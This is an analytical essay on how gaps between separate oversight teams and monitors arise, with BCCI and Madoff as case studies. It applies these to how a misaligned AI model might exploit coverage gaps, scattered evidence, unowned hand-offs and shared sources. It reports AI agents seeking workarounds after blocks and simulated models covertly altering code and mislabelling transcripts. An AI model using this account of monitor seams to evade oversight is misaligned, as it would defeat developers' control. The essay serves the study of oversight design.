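# Gaps between separate oversight teams and monitors, and how a misaligned AI model might exploit them

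## Why oversight is divided, and where gaps can arise

Companies that develop AI models divide oversight of them among several teams. Testers examine a model before release, security staff guard the networks it runs on, automated programs scan the records of its work, and a few people read some of what those programs flag. Outside evaluators and regulators each see some further part. Banks, hospitals and intelligence services have divided oversight in much the same way for far longer. Could an AI model do something that none of its overseers notices, and could a model working against its developer find and exploit such gaps?

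Each of these watchers is a monitor, meaning a person, team or program that watches part of an insider's activity and can raise an alert.

### Insiders and misaligned models

Most of what is known about insiders comes from human cases. *Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines an insider as anyone who has or once had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. This includes repair technicians with badges as well as employees, and the harm can come from carelessness as well as malice. Here, an insider means a person or AI model that has authorised access and can misuse it. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, reduce the official definitions to authorised access plus damaging action, neither of which requires a human. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier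 AI Safety Decisions* (2026) is more cautious and calls a scheming AI "somewhat analogous" to a human insider.

A misaligned model pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways this can happen unintentionally. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human graders that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. A model may also draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

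Developers plan for misalignment because they cannot yet rule it out. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. One difficulty is that models can now often detect a test, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes, so a good result may be weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, frontier models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Real incidents in 2026 included attempts by AI agents to break into government websites and outside companies.

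None of this shows that any particular model is misaligned in a lasting way. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues concede that behaviour in contrived tests does not necessarily carry over into ordinary use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August. Even a low risk warrants planning, and the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already began its analysis with sabotage as a threat model.

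A developer that plans this way needs an AI control protocol, a set of rules for using an AI model safely even if it is misaligned. The protocol must rely on monitoring, limits on access and human review rather than on the model's good intentions.

### Reasons for dividing the work

There are good reasons why a single overseer rarely sees everything, even though that would leave no gaps between teams.

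The most obvious reason to divide oversight is that it requires different kinds of expertise. CISA advises organisations to draw their insider-threat teams from security, legal, human resources and operations, as Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guidance Targets Insider Threat Risks* reported. A personnel officer and a network engineer may each recognise a warning sign that means nothing to the other, such as a grievance or a strange login. Overseeing AI models takes an even wider range of expertise, including biologists to judge whether an answer about a pathogen is dangerous and programmers to judge whether code hides a flaw.

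Oversight is also divided because AI agents produce far more transcripts than people can read. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026. Its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, people read at most about one in a million of the total. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 a week, they would need about two years to read them all. A company could speed up in an emergency, they say, though perhaps not by enough. Layers of programs therefore have to do most of the reviewing and pass a small fraction to people. Searching old transcripts also takes a lot of work. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find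 four models* reports that Anthropic's sweep of those transcripts flagged 9.2 million for a closer look, and that an incident from January came to light only in August.

Dividing oversight also helps keep it independent, because a team that built a model, or whose bonus depends on releasing it, should not be its only judge. For its pilot report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) sought one review from its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and another from METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists testing by the British and American governments' AI institutes. Accountants use a stricter version called segregation of duties, which divides a sensitive process so that no single party can complete it alone. Collusion, meaning cooperation between parties whom an organisation had separated as a safeguard, can undermine all these arrangements.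 CISA uses the word more narrowly, for insiders who work with an outside criminal or spy. With AI, collusion can also occur between a person and a model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* compared an example safety argument, written for a company called RobotCorp, with British guidance on human insiders, and found that the argument had left out an AI model's possible malign influence over employees.

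Secrecy divides oversight because a full description of the defences would help the people they are meant to stop. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) therefore proposes that developers send details of their insider defences to regulators in confidence and keep them out of public summaries. As a result, fewer people can check those defences. Anthropic had a Claude model review its August risk report before publication, and the model objected that the company had redacted its entire account of one of the incidents most informative about alignment.

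The law also divides oversight between developers and governments. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both provide for incident reporting, which gives regulators reports of incidents while the developer sees the activity itself. The Next Web noted that under the European rules and similar proposals, the duty to report starts only once the company knows of an incident. A regulator that relies on these reports cannot catch what the developer's own monitors have missed. On a classified government network, the government may see activity that the developer cannot, because developer staff without security clearance are not allowed to read what a model does there.

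### Four kinds of seam

Each of these divisions creates a seam, a boundary between two monitors or teams where evidence, responsibility or authority can go missing. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976), an early sociological study of what happens at such boundaries, examined the public inquiries into three major disasters to find the conditions under which large failures of intelligence develop. The common features included rigid institutional beliefs, distracting decoys, and complaints from outsiders that the organisations neglected. The neglected complaints are the most relevant to oversight because they show that someone had noticed a problem.

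Seams fail in different ways, and a remedy for one kind can be useless or harmful for another.

A coverage gap exists when no monitor is responsible for an activity. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, a study of the US Veterans Affairs health system, describes a case in which biopsy results went to a clinician on maternity leave and nobody received them because nobody was covering the inbox. Appointing a stand-in does not always close the gap. Another clinician in the study, who was covering for a colleague, received more than 200 notifications in one day and missed an abnormal result.

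Monitors can also miss a problem because of scattered evidence, where each monitor sees a part that looks minor and nobody sees the whole. For example, three teachers might each excuse a pupil from one lesson without anyone noticing that the pupil has missed most of a day. Evidence can be scattered over time, too. Belgian doctors interviewed for *Untimely follow-up after cervical cancer screening* described results that arrive in pieces, the virus test before the cell analysis, which makes them easier to overlook. The natural remedy is a joined record, a single file where someone reads several monitors' alerts and evidence about one subject together. But joining records conflicts with the reasons for dividing oversight, above all secrecy and law.

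In an unowned hand-off, a clear concern passes from one team to another and neither takes responsibility for resolving it. *Closing the loop on test results to reduce communication failures* reports a trial in which notice of an abnormal test result went to two clinicians instead of one. Follow-up fell because each believed the other would act, but it improved when the radiologist also telephoned. A second recipient would have helped if the problem had been an unattended inbox, but it made confusion over responsibility worse, so adding reviewers won't fix every oversight failure. This confusion is not unusual. *Communicating blood test results in primary care*, a systematic review, found that clinicians, other staff and patients disagreed or were unclear about who had to follow results up.

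The fourth kind of seam, a shared source, is the hardest to see from inside because everything appears to be in order. It occurs when apparently separate monitors rely on the same information, often supplied by the party they are watching. Two references for a job applicant, for example, may agree because the applicant drafted both. Counting the monitors then overstates how much checking has been done. AI development is prone to this because AI agents already summarise, filter and analyse the findings of safety evaluations. If three teams rely on a model's own summary, the model could mislead all of them at once, and the transcripts that models mislabelled in the simulations by Lynch and colleagues suggest how.

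Real failures often involve more than one kind of gap. A regulator that waits for a developer's report relies on the same source of information as the developer's monitors, so if those monitors have a coverage gap, the regulator has it too.

### Gaps that exist and gaps that someone uses

A gap can stay open for a long time without anyone exploiting it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, programs that block help with biological weapons, had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, mostly through outside vendors, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody was reviewing the traffic either. The February risk report missed the gap because, in Anthropic's words, it "did not consider our human feedback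 platforms as a risk surface".

Afterwards Anthropic ran one of its models over every human message from the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have had harmful as well as legitimate uses. This is decent evidence that the gap went largely unused, though it depends on a single model having picked out the right transcripts. A few contractors did exploit another flaw in the same platforms. They obtained a key that let them run models, including one of Anthropic's most capable, outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider told the company about it. The insiders in both episodes were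 people, but a model could likewise leave one gap largely unused and exploit another.

A gap in oversight matters more when someone can deliberately exploit it than when activity falls into it by chance. Suppose no monitor covers 2% of all activity. About 2% of accidents and careless mistakes will happen there, and a developer could reasonably call its oversight 98% complete. But an insider who can find the gap and move into it can do everything harmful there, so the 98% figure doesn't measure protection against that insider. Most of the time, activity falls into most gaps only by chance.

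To exploit a gap in oversight deliberately, an insider needs to know how the organisation divides that oversight. Human insiders often learn this from doing their jobs, and SecurityInfoWatch's *Why CISA's New Insider Threat Guidance Is a Call to Action* observes that they may know exactly where controls are weakest. An AI model can be in a similar position. Anthropic gave the model that reviewed its August risk report access to internal Slack channels, documents and the company's codebase. This was a sensible way to get a well-informed critic, but it also shows how much a model may be able to read about the organisation.

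Knowing about a gap in oversight is of little use to a model unless it has some choice over where its activity appears. Similarly, a bank clerk who knows that nobody audits the overseas branch cannot exploit this while working only at the front counter. How much choice a model has depends on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls access and permissions, meaning which channels it can act through and which actions it may take there. This ranges from almost none for an agent that can work only inside one logged environment to a good deal for an agent with many tools and accounts.

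The last requirement is feedback on whether anyone noticed. Silence may mean that nobody is looking or that somebody is quietly building a case. An insider who plans a single act can take that risk, but one who means to carry on for months needs some way to tell the difference, such as questions that never come or an inquiry that closes. Oversight gives AI models this feedback unevenly. When a monitor blocks an action, the model can tell at once, and Pistillo and colleagues report that agents go on looking for workarounds after a block. When a monitor instead flags an action for a person to read some days later, the model learns nothing from the flag in the meantime.

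For every case below, from banks and spies to the AI incidents of 2026, we ask whether the insider knew how oversight was divided, could choose where to act, and could tell whether anyone had noticed. If any of these conditions is missing, the gap may still have allowed great damage, but the case is weak evidence that a deceiver can deliberately exploit such gaps.

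## BCCI: a bank arranged so that no supervisor saw the whole

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) operated in about 70 countries when supervisors closed it in July 1991, after its auditors had reported fraud running into billions of dollars. Its founder, the Pakistani banker Agha Hasan Abedi, decided where each part of the bank would sit, and therefore who would supervise and audit it. He could create gaps in oversight himself, whereas most insiders have to find them in an organisation that other people designed.

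### How Abedi built the bank

BCCI's holding company was in Luxembourg and owned two main banks, BCCI SA in Luxembourg and BCCI Overseas in the Cayman Islands. Anthony Nelson, a Treasury minister, told the House of Commons that BCCI SA had 47 branches in 13 countries and BCCI Overseas had 63 in 28, while the group's other subsidiaries and affiliates ran 255 offices (Hansard, 1992). Very little of the business took place in Luxembourg or the Cayman Islands. Abedi and his deputy, Swaleh Naqvi, ran the group from London.

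Two accounting firms split the audit the same way. Ernst & Whinney audited the holding company and the Luxembourg bank, Price Waterhouse audited the Cayman bank, and neither had the right to audit everything. Masihur Rahman, BCCI's chief financial officer, later testified that when one BCCI company dealt with another, an auditor who could see only one set of books got "half a picture". He also said that he had insisted on large, reputable auditors because the structure worried him, so two famous firms could look like extra protection to someone inside the bank.

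### Why each supervisor looked to another

The Luxembourg Monetary Institute was formally responsible for supervising the whole of BCCI. In 1983 the Basel Committee, a forum of bank supervisors from the main industrial countries, had agreed that the supervisor in a bank's home country should oversee its worldwide business. But GAO's *International Banking* (1994), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, quotes the institute's complaint that 98 percent of the group's activities fell outside its jurisdiction. The institute did not even have the right to obtain BCCI's records in London.

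The Cayman authorities did not regulate the banks they licensed, which was why banks wanted a Cayman licence. BCCI's managers worked in Britain, but the Bank of England regarded BCCI as a foreign bank and therefore the responsibility of Luxembourg and the Caymans. The Banking Act of 1979 encouraged this view by in effect letting a foreign authorisation replace a British assessment. The Bank of England refused BCCI full banking status but licensed it in June 1980 to take deposits, according to the House of Lords judgment in *Three Rivers District Council v Bank of England*. Nelson defended the Bank of England's early decisions partly because Luxembourg was not complaining and the auditors were not qualifying their reports. But Luxembourg could see only a small part of the business, and each auditor only a part of it, so their silence was weak evidence that the bank was sound.

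In the United States, the Federal Reserve saw a few state-licensed BCCI branches that could not take deposits from Americans, and it considered them the states' concern.

The supervisors knew this arrangement was unsatisfactory. In 1985 Luxembourg suggested that the Bank of England make BCCI set up a separate British company, which would have made the Bank of England its lead supervisor. *The Regulators*, a chapter of the US Senate inquiry into BCCI, reports that the Bank of England discouraged the idea. Its executive director Brian Quinn later explained, "You become lead regulator of an organisation you believe you can regulate." That December, Bank of England examiners spent a week in BCCI's London offices. One of them wrote in a memo afterwards that the real head office was plainly on six floors of 100 Leadenhall Street and that the Bank of England was "effectively" the prime supervisor.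 In the same memo, the examiner proposed offering BCCI a better legal status in Britain if it moved its central staff out of the building. This was a clear case of an unowned hand-off, because Luxembourg had passed the problem to the supervisor best placed to deal with it, and an official there agreed with the diagnosis but looked for a way to send the problem abroad.

Luxembourg then pressed for a "college" of supervisors, which formed in 1987 and first met in 1988. Four BCCI managers and three Price Waterhouse partners attended. The supervisors heard about very large loans to a handful of customers but, according to the British inquiry, did not examine them in detail or ask for a timetable to reduce them. A House of Commons committee, quoted by GAO, later concluded that such a college could help supervisors share information but could not replace a lead supervisor.

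### How far the structure was deliberate

Senators John Kerry and Hank Brown led the Senate inquiry. Their report, *The BCCI Affair* (Kerry and Brown, 1992), concludes that Abedi conceived the structure "for the specific purpose of evading regulation or control by governments". John Heimann, who had supervised nationally chartered American banks as Comptroller of the Currency, told the inquiry that this was a familiar method. People who want to manipulate banks, he testified, "find it easiest to do so if they operate between different supervisory regimes". Within the United States, some owners of both state and national banks had moved assets from one to the other to improve examination results, until the agencies began to coordinate their visits.

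Abedi's purpose is still partly an inference from how the structure worked, and some evidence counts against that inference. Naqvi told the college that the group ought to have one supervisor for everything, and Nelson described a bank that seemed constantly to be looking for a proper supervisory home. But Nelson added that BCCI procrastinated whenever it might have found one, and he summed up its guiding principle as "divide and deceive". Naqvi also asked for a single supervisor while opposing the admission of new members, perhaps including the United States, to the only joint body that existed. Kerry and Brown suspect that he feared what the Federal Reserve would do once it learned of the loans. On balance, their reading is more convincing.

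BCCI therefore had all three things an insider needs to deliberately exploit a gap between supervisors. It knew how oversight was divided because Abedi had arranged much of the division. It could also choose where to act. When Heimann, then New York's banking regulator, stopped a front man from buying a bank for BCCI in the 1970s, BCCI tried again with another front man and another bank. When, in 1989, its American offices had to start documenting the source of incoming money, transfers to those offices fell and most of the dollar business went to other banks.

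BCCI got excellent feedback on how closely its auditors and supervisors were watching it. Every year the auditors sent BCCI's managers a list of concerns, and at meetings of the college of supervisors the managers could hear how little the supervisors were asking. Price Waterhouse cut off this feedback only in early 1990, when it took its suspicions to the Bank of England before telling BCCI's board.

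### What the American agencies knew separately

BCCI secretly bought a Washington bank, Financial General Bankshares, which was later renamed First American. The purchase was made through a holding company called CCAH, in the name of Middle Eastern investors, many of whom were nominees holding their shares on BCCI's behalf. BCCI lent them money against the shares and did not expect them to repay it, so it could take the shares at any time by calling in the loans.

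The Federal Reserve had to approve the purchase. It suspected that BCCI was behind the investors and repeatedly asked whether it was. But the Comptroller's office held evidence that the Federal Reserve lacked. In 1978 one of the office's examiners in London reported that BCCI used nominees to buy banks. That year the office's staff also feared that Ghaith Pharaon, a Saudi businessman who was buying the National Bank of Georgia, might be an "alter ego" for BCCI. The London report apparently never reached the colleagues who were dealing with Pharaon, and the office passed neither suspicion to the Federal Reserve. Kerry and Brown call this failure inadvertent. The Federal Reserve approved the Washington purchase in August 1981 without comparing it with the one in Georgia, though BCCI was the "investment advisor" in both.

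Scattered evidence about BCCI continued to accumulate. By early 1985 the CIA knew that BCCI secretly owned First American. It told the Treasury and the Comptroller's office, neither of which supervised First American, but did not tell the Federal Reserve. Later that year the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation asked the CIA for any adverse information about Pharaon, who wanted to buy a bank in California. The CIA had a memorandum on BCCI's plan to acquire American banks but reported nothing. Kerry and Brown think it either did not know of Pharaon's link to BCCI or had not cross-referenced the two names. The California bank later failed, at an estimated cost to the deposit insurance fund of $130 million to $140 million. The Federal Reserve had made a similar mistake in 1981, when it asked the CIA about the investors but not about BCCI. Combining the agencies' records would have helped here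 only if someone had filed the front men and BCCI under the same subject.

Better information sharing would not have solved the whole problem, because the Federal Reserve also made poor use of the information it had and repeatedly relied on answers from the party under suspicion. The investors had given it contradictory and implausible accounts of how they came to invest, but it approved the deal after assurances from their lawyers, including Clark Clifford, a former defence secretary. In the winter of 1988–89, agents of the US tax authority told it that BCCI was said to own First American. It asked First American's managers and lawyers, who denied this, and in February 1989 it found no evidence of irregular contacts. When it received another hint that December, it questioned Robert Altman, who was both First American's president and BCCI's lawyer.

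### What the Bank of England withheld

In December 1989, a Bank of England official mentioned informally that some First American shareholders had loans from BCCI. When the Federal Reserve asked for details in early 1990, the Bank of England replied that it was having difficulty obtaining them.

By that spring, however, Price Waterhouse had told the Bank of England about huge losses and evidence of fraud at BCCI. Its audit reports showed about $850 million of lending secured on CCAH shares. The Bank of England feared that depositors would rush to withdraw their money and BCCI would collapse if this became known. In April it agreed to a rescue in which the government of Abu Dhabi would cover the losses, Price Waterhouse would certify the accounts for another year, and BCCI would move its headquarters and records to Abu Dhabi. Kerry and Brown describe the result as collusion to keep the public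 uninformed. They estimate that the Bank of England's silence delayed a full American investigation by about eight months.

The governor of the Bank of England, Robin Leigh-Pemberton, told MPs that the evidence at that stage pointed to individual frauds rather than fraud throughout BCCI, and that even a hint of official doubt would be "the kiss of death". He had a point, since a supervisor that causes a run may hurt the depositors it is supposed to protect. But this also means that a monitor with a stake in the outcome may hold back evidence that another monitor needs, even if the two have a good channel for sharing it.

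Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney, did not have that stake, and he broke the deadlock. He had begun investigating BCCI in 1989 on information from Kerry's subcommittee. In November 1990 his office told the Federal Reserve what the audit reports contained. A Federal Reserve examiner read one in London the next month, and a formal investigation opened on 3 January 1991. In Britain, planning for a restructured BCCI continued until late June, when Price Waterhouse delivered a draft report describing fraud "on a significant scale". The Bank of England led the worldwide closure on 5 July. It also had reason to know that Morgenthau was weeks away from an indictment that would have destroyed the bank anyway. Kerry and Brown give Morgenthau most of the credit, though they are not neutral, because their own inquiry had supplied the first leads. The draft report was also a strong reason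 to close BCCI by itself. But the auditors had already been reporting fraud for more than a year, and the prospect of an indictment made a quiet rescue impossible.

### One auditor for the whole group

The divided audit had ended some years earlier. After BCCI disclosed losses of around $500 million in its treasury operations, Ernst & Whinney said in May 1986 that it would resign unless it could audit the entire group and BCCI improved its management and records. It resigned, and from 1987 Price Waterhouse was the sole auditor of the consolidated accounts.

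The timing only loosely supports Nelson's statement to the Commons that the full fraud did not begin to emerge until a single firm audited the bank worldwide and the supervisors met as a college. In its audit for 1987, Price Waterhouse raised concerns about accounts worth nearly $1 billion, including $318 million lent to one shipping group, equal to 23 percent of BCCI's capital. It signed BCCI's annual accounts for that year and the next two. In April 1990 it told the Bank of England that some transactions were "false and deceitful". That November it learned that Naqvi was holding about 6,000 files it had never seen, and in them it found fictitious loans and hundreds of millions of dollars in unrecorded deposits.

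Even with one auditor, the discovery took more than three years. The split audit had not hidden everything from Price Waterhouse, either. The firm had audited the Cayman bank, where much of the fraud took place, since 1975, and almost every problem in its reports of early 1990 had already appeared in earlier ones. The single audit also left a gap within the firm, whose British and American partnerships were legally separate. *The BCCI Affair* found no evidence that the British partnership had told the American one about the First American loans.

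Price Waterhouse argued that BCCI had deceived it. It said managers had colluded with major customers to supply false confirmations, and that against collusion at that level even a well-run audit may need several years to prove what it suspects. The accountancy profession's disciplinary body eventually fined the firm £150,000, plus £825,000 in costs, over the audits for 1987 to 1989. Accountancy Age's *BCCI* quotes the firm's chairman, who responded that criminal convictions had proved the deception and cited Lord Justice Bingham, the judge who led the British inquiry: "I rather doubt if other auditors, similarly placed, would have acted very differently."

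Bingham was harder on the Bank of England. In extracts in The Independent's *Bingham Report on BCCI* (1992), he criticises it for relying too heavily on the auditors when the duty to supervise was its own. In early 1990 Roger Barnes, the head of its banking supervision department, heard Price Waterhouse's doubts about BCCI at two meetings and did not mention them to the board that advised on supervision. Bingham also thought that Price Waterhouse, which had assumed the Bank of England was "broadly in the picture", should have reported the fraud more plainly and persistently. No court settled how much blame the Bank of England deserved, because BCCI's liquidators abandoned their claim against it (Financial Regulation International, *Trial Judge gives judgment on costs award*).

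### Consolidated supervision as the remedy

Bingham's main recommendation was to outlaw group structures that deny supervisors a clear view of the business. Lawmakers and supervisors had already moved in that direction by requiring consolidated supervision, in which one authority monitors a bank's worldwide activities as a whole.

The US Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act of 1991 bars a foreign bank from entering the country unless a home supervisor oversees it on this basis and the bank agrees to give American supervisors the information they want. It also lets the Federal Reserve examine any American office of a foreign bank and lets federal supervisors shut down illegal or unsound operations.

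The Basle Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) set out four rules for supervisors everywhere:

- A home supervisor capable of consolidated supervision should oversee every international bank.
- A bank should open an office abroad only with the consent of both the home and the host supervisor.
- Home supervisors should have the right to gather information from their banks' foreign offices.
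- A host supervisor that finds any of these conditions unmet may restrict the bank or keep it out.

To prevent hand-offs that nobody is responsible for, one provision requires any supervisor who sees that a bank's structure makes the usual division of responsibility unsuitable to open talks about who should take charge. A supervisor who does nothing is treated as having accepted the usual division. Had this rule applied in 1985, when the Bank of England concluded that it was the real supervisor, the Bank would have had to open such talks.

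But the rules depend on supervisors applying them. GAO pointed out that the 1983 agreement already gave adequate guidance on consolidated supervision, and that BCCI escaped such supervision because nobody carried out the guidance. The new standards were more firmly worded but still voluntary and fairly general, and supervisors knew little about whether their counterparts abroad followed them. *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), a law journal article, argued more bluntly that the standards did not significantly improve regulation and left gaps that banks could use. The American act was stricter, but Kerry and Brown noted that it would still admit a bank from a country with a lax supervisor.

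Consolidated supervision also does little to make one authority tell another what it knows, which was the failure between the Comptroller's office and the Federal Reserve, and later between the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England. Kerry and Brown suggested that the American agencies consider a common database of every bank's applications, examination reports and correspondence. The Basel Committee reviewed information-sharing between countries and decided that it could not yet usefully write minimum standards for it. Supervisors promised their best efforts, particularly where there were documented allegations of fraud, but still decided case by case what to share. Banks that pool their own monitoring of suspicious customers have since had to work out similar terms for sharing information. Because supervisors had trouble applying the 1992 standards, a working group drew up 29 recommendations,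 which the Basel Committee published in *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (1996).

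## Madoff: two examination teams that relied on the man they were examining

Bernard Madoff ran a well-known share-trading firm in New York and, inside it, an investment business that reported steady profits from fictitious trades. The investment business was a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with money from new ones. Unlike BCCI, which had confused its supervisors by spreading itself across countries, Madoff was overseen mainly by a single national agency, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC had not found the fraud when he confessed in December 2008.

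H. David Kotz, the SEC's Inspector General, then investigated his own agency. His staff searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people. He told the Senate that the SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*). The most detailed complaint came from Harry Markopolos, who sent the SEC versions of it in 2000, 2001 and 2005. In the last version, he listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

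### Two offices, one examination

In May 2003, a hedge fund manager told the SEC that nobody else could reproduce Madoff's returns and questioned whether he was really trading options in the volume he claimed. The SEC's examination unit in Washington, known as OCIE, did not act on the complaint for more than six months, and did so only after another tip, in December, alleged front-running (trading ahead of a customer's large order). According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), the unit limited its examination to front-running because that was its area of expertise. In January 2004, one of its managers discussed with the hedge fund manager whether Madoff was carrying out his strategy at all, but nobody revised the examination plan. Some of the examiners said they never saw the original complaint.

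In April 2004, New York examiners inspecting an unrelated investment adviser found internal emails about the money the adviser had placed with Madoff. One email explained step by step that he could not be trading the options he reported, because the exchanges did not handle enough of them and nobody could plausibly have taken the other side in private deals. The examiners passed the emails to colleagues who inspected brokers, and the head of that group agreed in May that the matter deserved an examination "when resources permit". His examiners were at Madoff's firm by the spring of 2005, and they too were looking for front-running.

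Neither office knew about the other's examination. The Washington office had not entered its examination in the SEC's tracking system, a step the group responsible regularly skipped. One of the New York examiners told the SEC Office of Inspector General (2009) that a database search was a normal part of preparation. He did not recall doing one, though without an entry from Washington it would probably have found nothing.

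The New York team learned of Washington's examination from Madoff. At first he denied managing money for hedge funds or evaded the question. On 26 May 2005 he admitted to trading for them, and added that the SEC should already know because he had told two senior Washington officials about 18 months earlier. John Nee, the assistant director in charge of the New York examination, emailed Washington that afternoon. In *Bernard Madoff Investment Securities*, an email chain between Swanson, Donohue and colleagues (2005), Eric Swanson answered within 20 minutes that Washington had an open examination "on this issue". Nine minutes later he asked a colleague, Mark Donohue, to remind him what they had done with it, and Donohue replied that "nothing's happened since we last spoke".

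Madoff therefore knew more about the SEC's oversight of him than either office did, just because both had questioned him. Nee told the SEC Office of Inspector General (2009) that Washington had stopped active work by then, so the two teams were never at the firm at once. That correction is fair, but an open examination that nobody is working on is even easier for another office to overlook than an active one.

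Madoff also learned from the New York examiners' questions what they suspected and what they had not thought of. They spent two and a half to three months at his firm, and he was in effect their only contact, sometimes for several hours a day.

Still, Madoff himself told the New York examiners what he knew about Washington, which he would not have done if he had depended on the two offices' ignorance of each other. The disclosure did him no harm. In June 2005, the SEC's Washington office sent New York two boxes containing original documents from Madoff's firm and a copy of Washington's entire work file, including the hedge fund manager's complaint. New York now had the material to combine the two offices' records, nearly three months before it finished its report. But Washington enclosed no summary of what it had found or left unresolved. Nee could not remember seeing the complaint, and he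 testified that his team mainly wanted more trading data from Washington.

### Records that all came from Madoff

The trading data in Washington's boxes and the data New York already held had both come from Madoff, so combining them gave the examiners more material but no second source.

The SEC had made the same mistake in 1992, when it suspected that an associate of Madoff's was running a Ponzi scheme. It learned that the associate had placed all his customers' money with Madoff, and it made sure they got it back. Kotz points out that the staff seem not to have considered that Madoff could have repaid the customers with other clients' money. The staff did ask for records kept by the Depository Trust Company (DTC), the central institution that holds shares for American brokers, but they got them from Madoff instead of from DTC. Kotz sees "an excellent chance" that asking DTC directly would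 have exposed the fraud, 16 years before Madoff confessed.

In its 2004 examination, the Washington team drafted a letter asking the NASD, the brokers' self-regulatory body, for independent trading data. It never sent the letter, on the grounds that reviewing the data would take too long.

The New York team did write to an outside institution. Nee asked Barclays, which Madoff was supposed to be using to clear trades, about several of the funds that invested with him. Barclays replied on 16 May 2005 that it had found no relevant transactions for March. Nee did not follow up on this important evidence, and the examiners working under him testified that he did not share the reply with them. They knew about the request, because one of them had written that he wanted the Barclays information before confronting Madoff.

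Nee explained that he thought the account might be with Barclays' British affiliate, and that he had written mainly to make Madoff admit he had hedge fund clients. Once Madoff did, the letter seemed moot because the team "would get the trading directly from him". Nee told the SEC Office of Inspector General that this was normal practice, because examiners rely on firms to supply accurate records under penalty of law. One of Kotz's investigators asked whether a firm accused of fraud would have an incentive to falsify its data. Nee agreed that it would, but said he did not think anyone had considered an elaborate hoax.

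Even when testing for front-running, the examiners assumed the trades were real. They compared the hedge funds' trades with the orders of Madoff's other customers, found no correlation, and concluded that he was not trading ahead of those orders. Invented trades can easily pass that test. Nee conceded that at the end of the examination he could not rule out some other illegal explanation for the returns.

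Markopolos's 2005 complaint led the SEC's enforcement division to investigate Madoff. Simona Suh, who worked on the investigation, testified to the SEC Inspector General that she soon learned both offices had already looked at the same allegations, and that New York had not referred its findings to enforcement. Her team asked the NASD whether Madoff held any options on a particular date. The NASD said he held none, and the team did not follow up. In 2006 Madoff gave the investigators his DTC account number. According to Talking Points Memo, he later told Kotz that he expected them to call DTC the following Monday and thought "it was the end game, over". They never called, which Kotz's report, quoted by Benefits Canada, describes as "perhaps the most egregious failure" of the investigation.

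Madoff had not counted on the SEC's failure to check with DTC. He controlled what the examiners saw as long as they got their information from him, and he was "astonished" that they never went elsewhere. When potential investors hesitated, he told them that the SEC had already examined him. Those investors thought they had an independent opinion of Madoff, but the SEC had largely relied on his own records and explanations.

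### How much the divisions mattered

The offices' ignorance of each other was embarrassing and wasteful, but it probably wasn't why they missed Madoff's fraud. Either office could have exposed him on its own with the powers it had, and neither did, even after they learned of each other. Better coordination from the start might only have produced one front-running examination instead of two, and a second examination adds little when both miss the same things.

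The division between broker and adviser examiners probably did more harm. The SEC examined brokers and investment advisers through separate programmes, and Nee did not think his office had sent the two kinds of examiner out together before about 2008. Madoff did not register as an adviser until 2006, so the broker examiners handled him. OCIE's managers told the SEC Office of Inspector General that the adviser staff would have known to verify the returns and check who held the clients' assets, but neither examination team asked the adviser staff for help.

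The suspicion changed when it passed from one group to the other. The examiners who first found the internal emails in 2004 took them as a sign of "some suspicion as to whether Madoff is trading at all", Kotz reports. The broker examiners who received them looked for improper trading instead. They had some reason to, because one email repeated a former Madoff trader's claim that Madoff picked out winning trades for the hedge fund. But they pursued only the allegation that fitted their expertise and left the more serious one alone. When one of the New York examiners raised other issues, Nee told him to keep his "eyes on the prize", meaning front-running.

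Inexperience also played a part. Peter Lamore, a New York examiner, had joined the SEC only in November 2003, and his team had no branch chief, the manager who would normally supervise it. But Lamore had traded shares and options for several years, and Nee, who set aside the Barclays reply, had been at the SEC since about 1991. More experience of the same kind of examination might not have helped.

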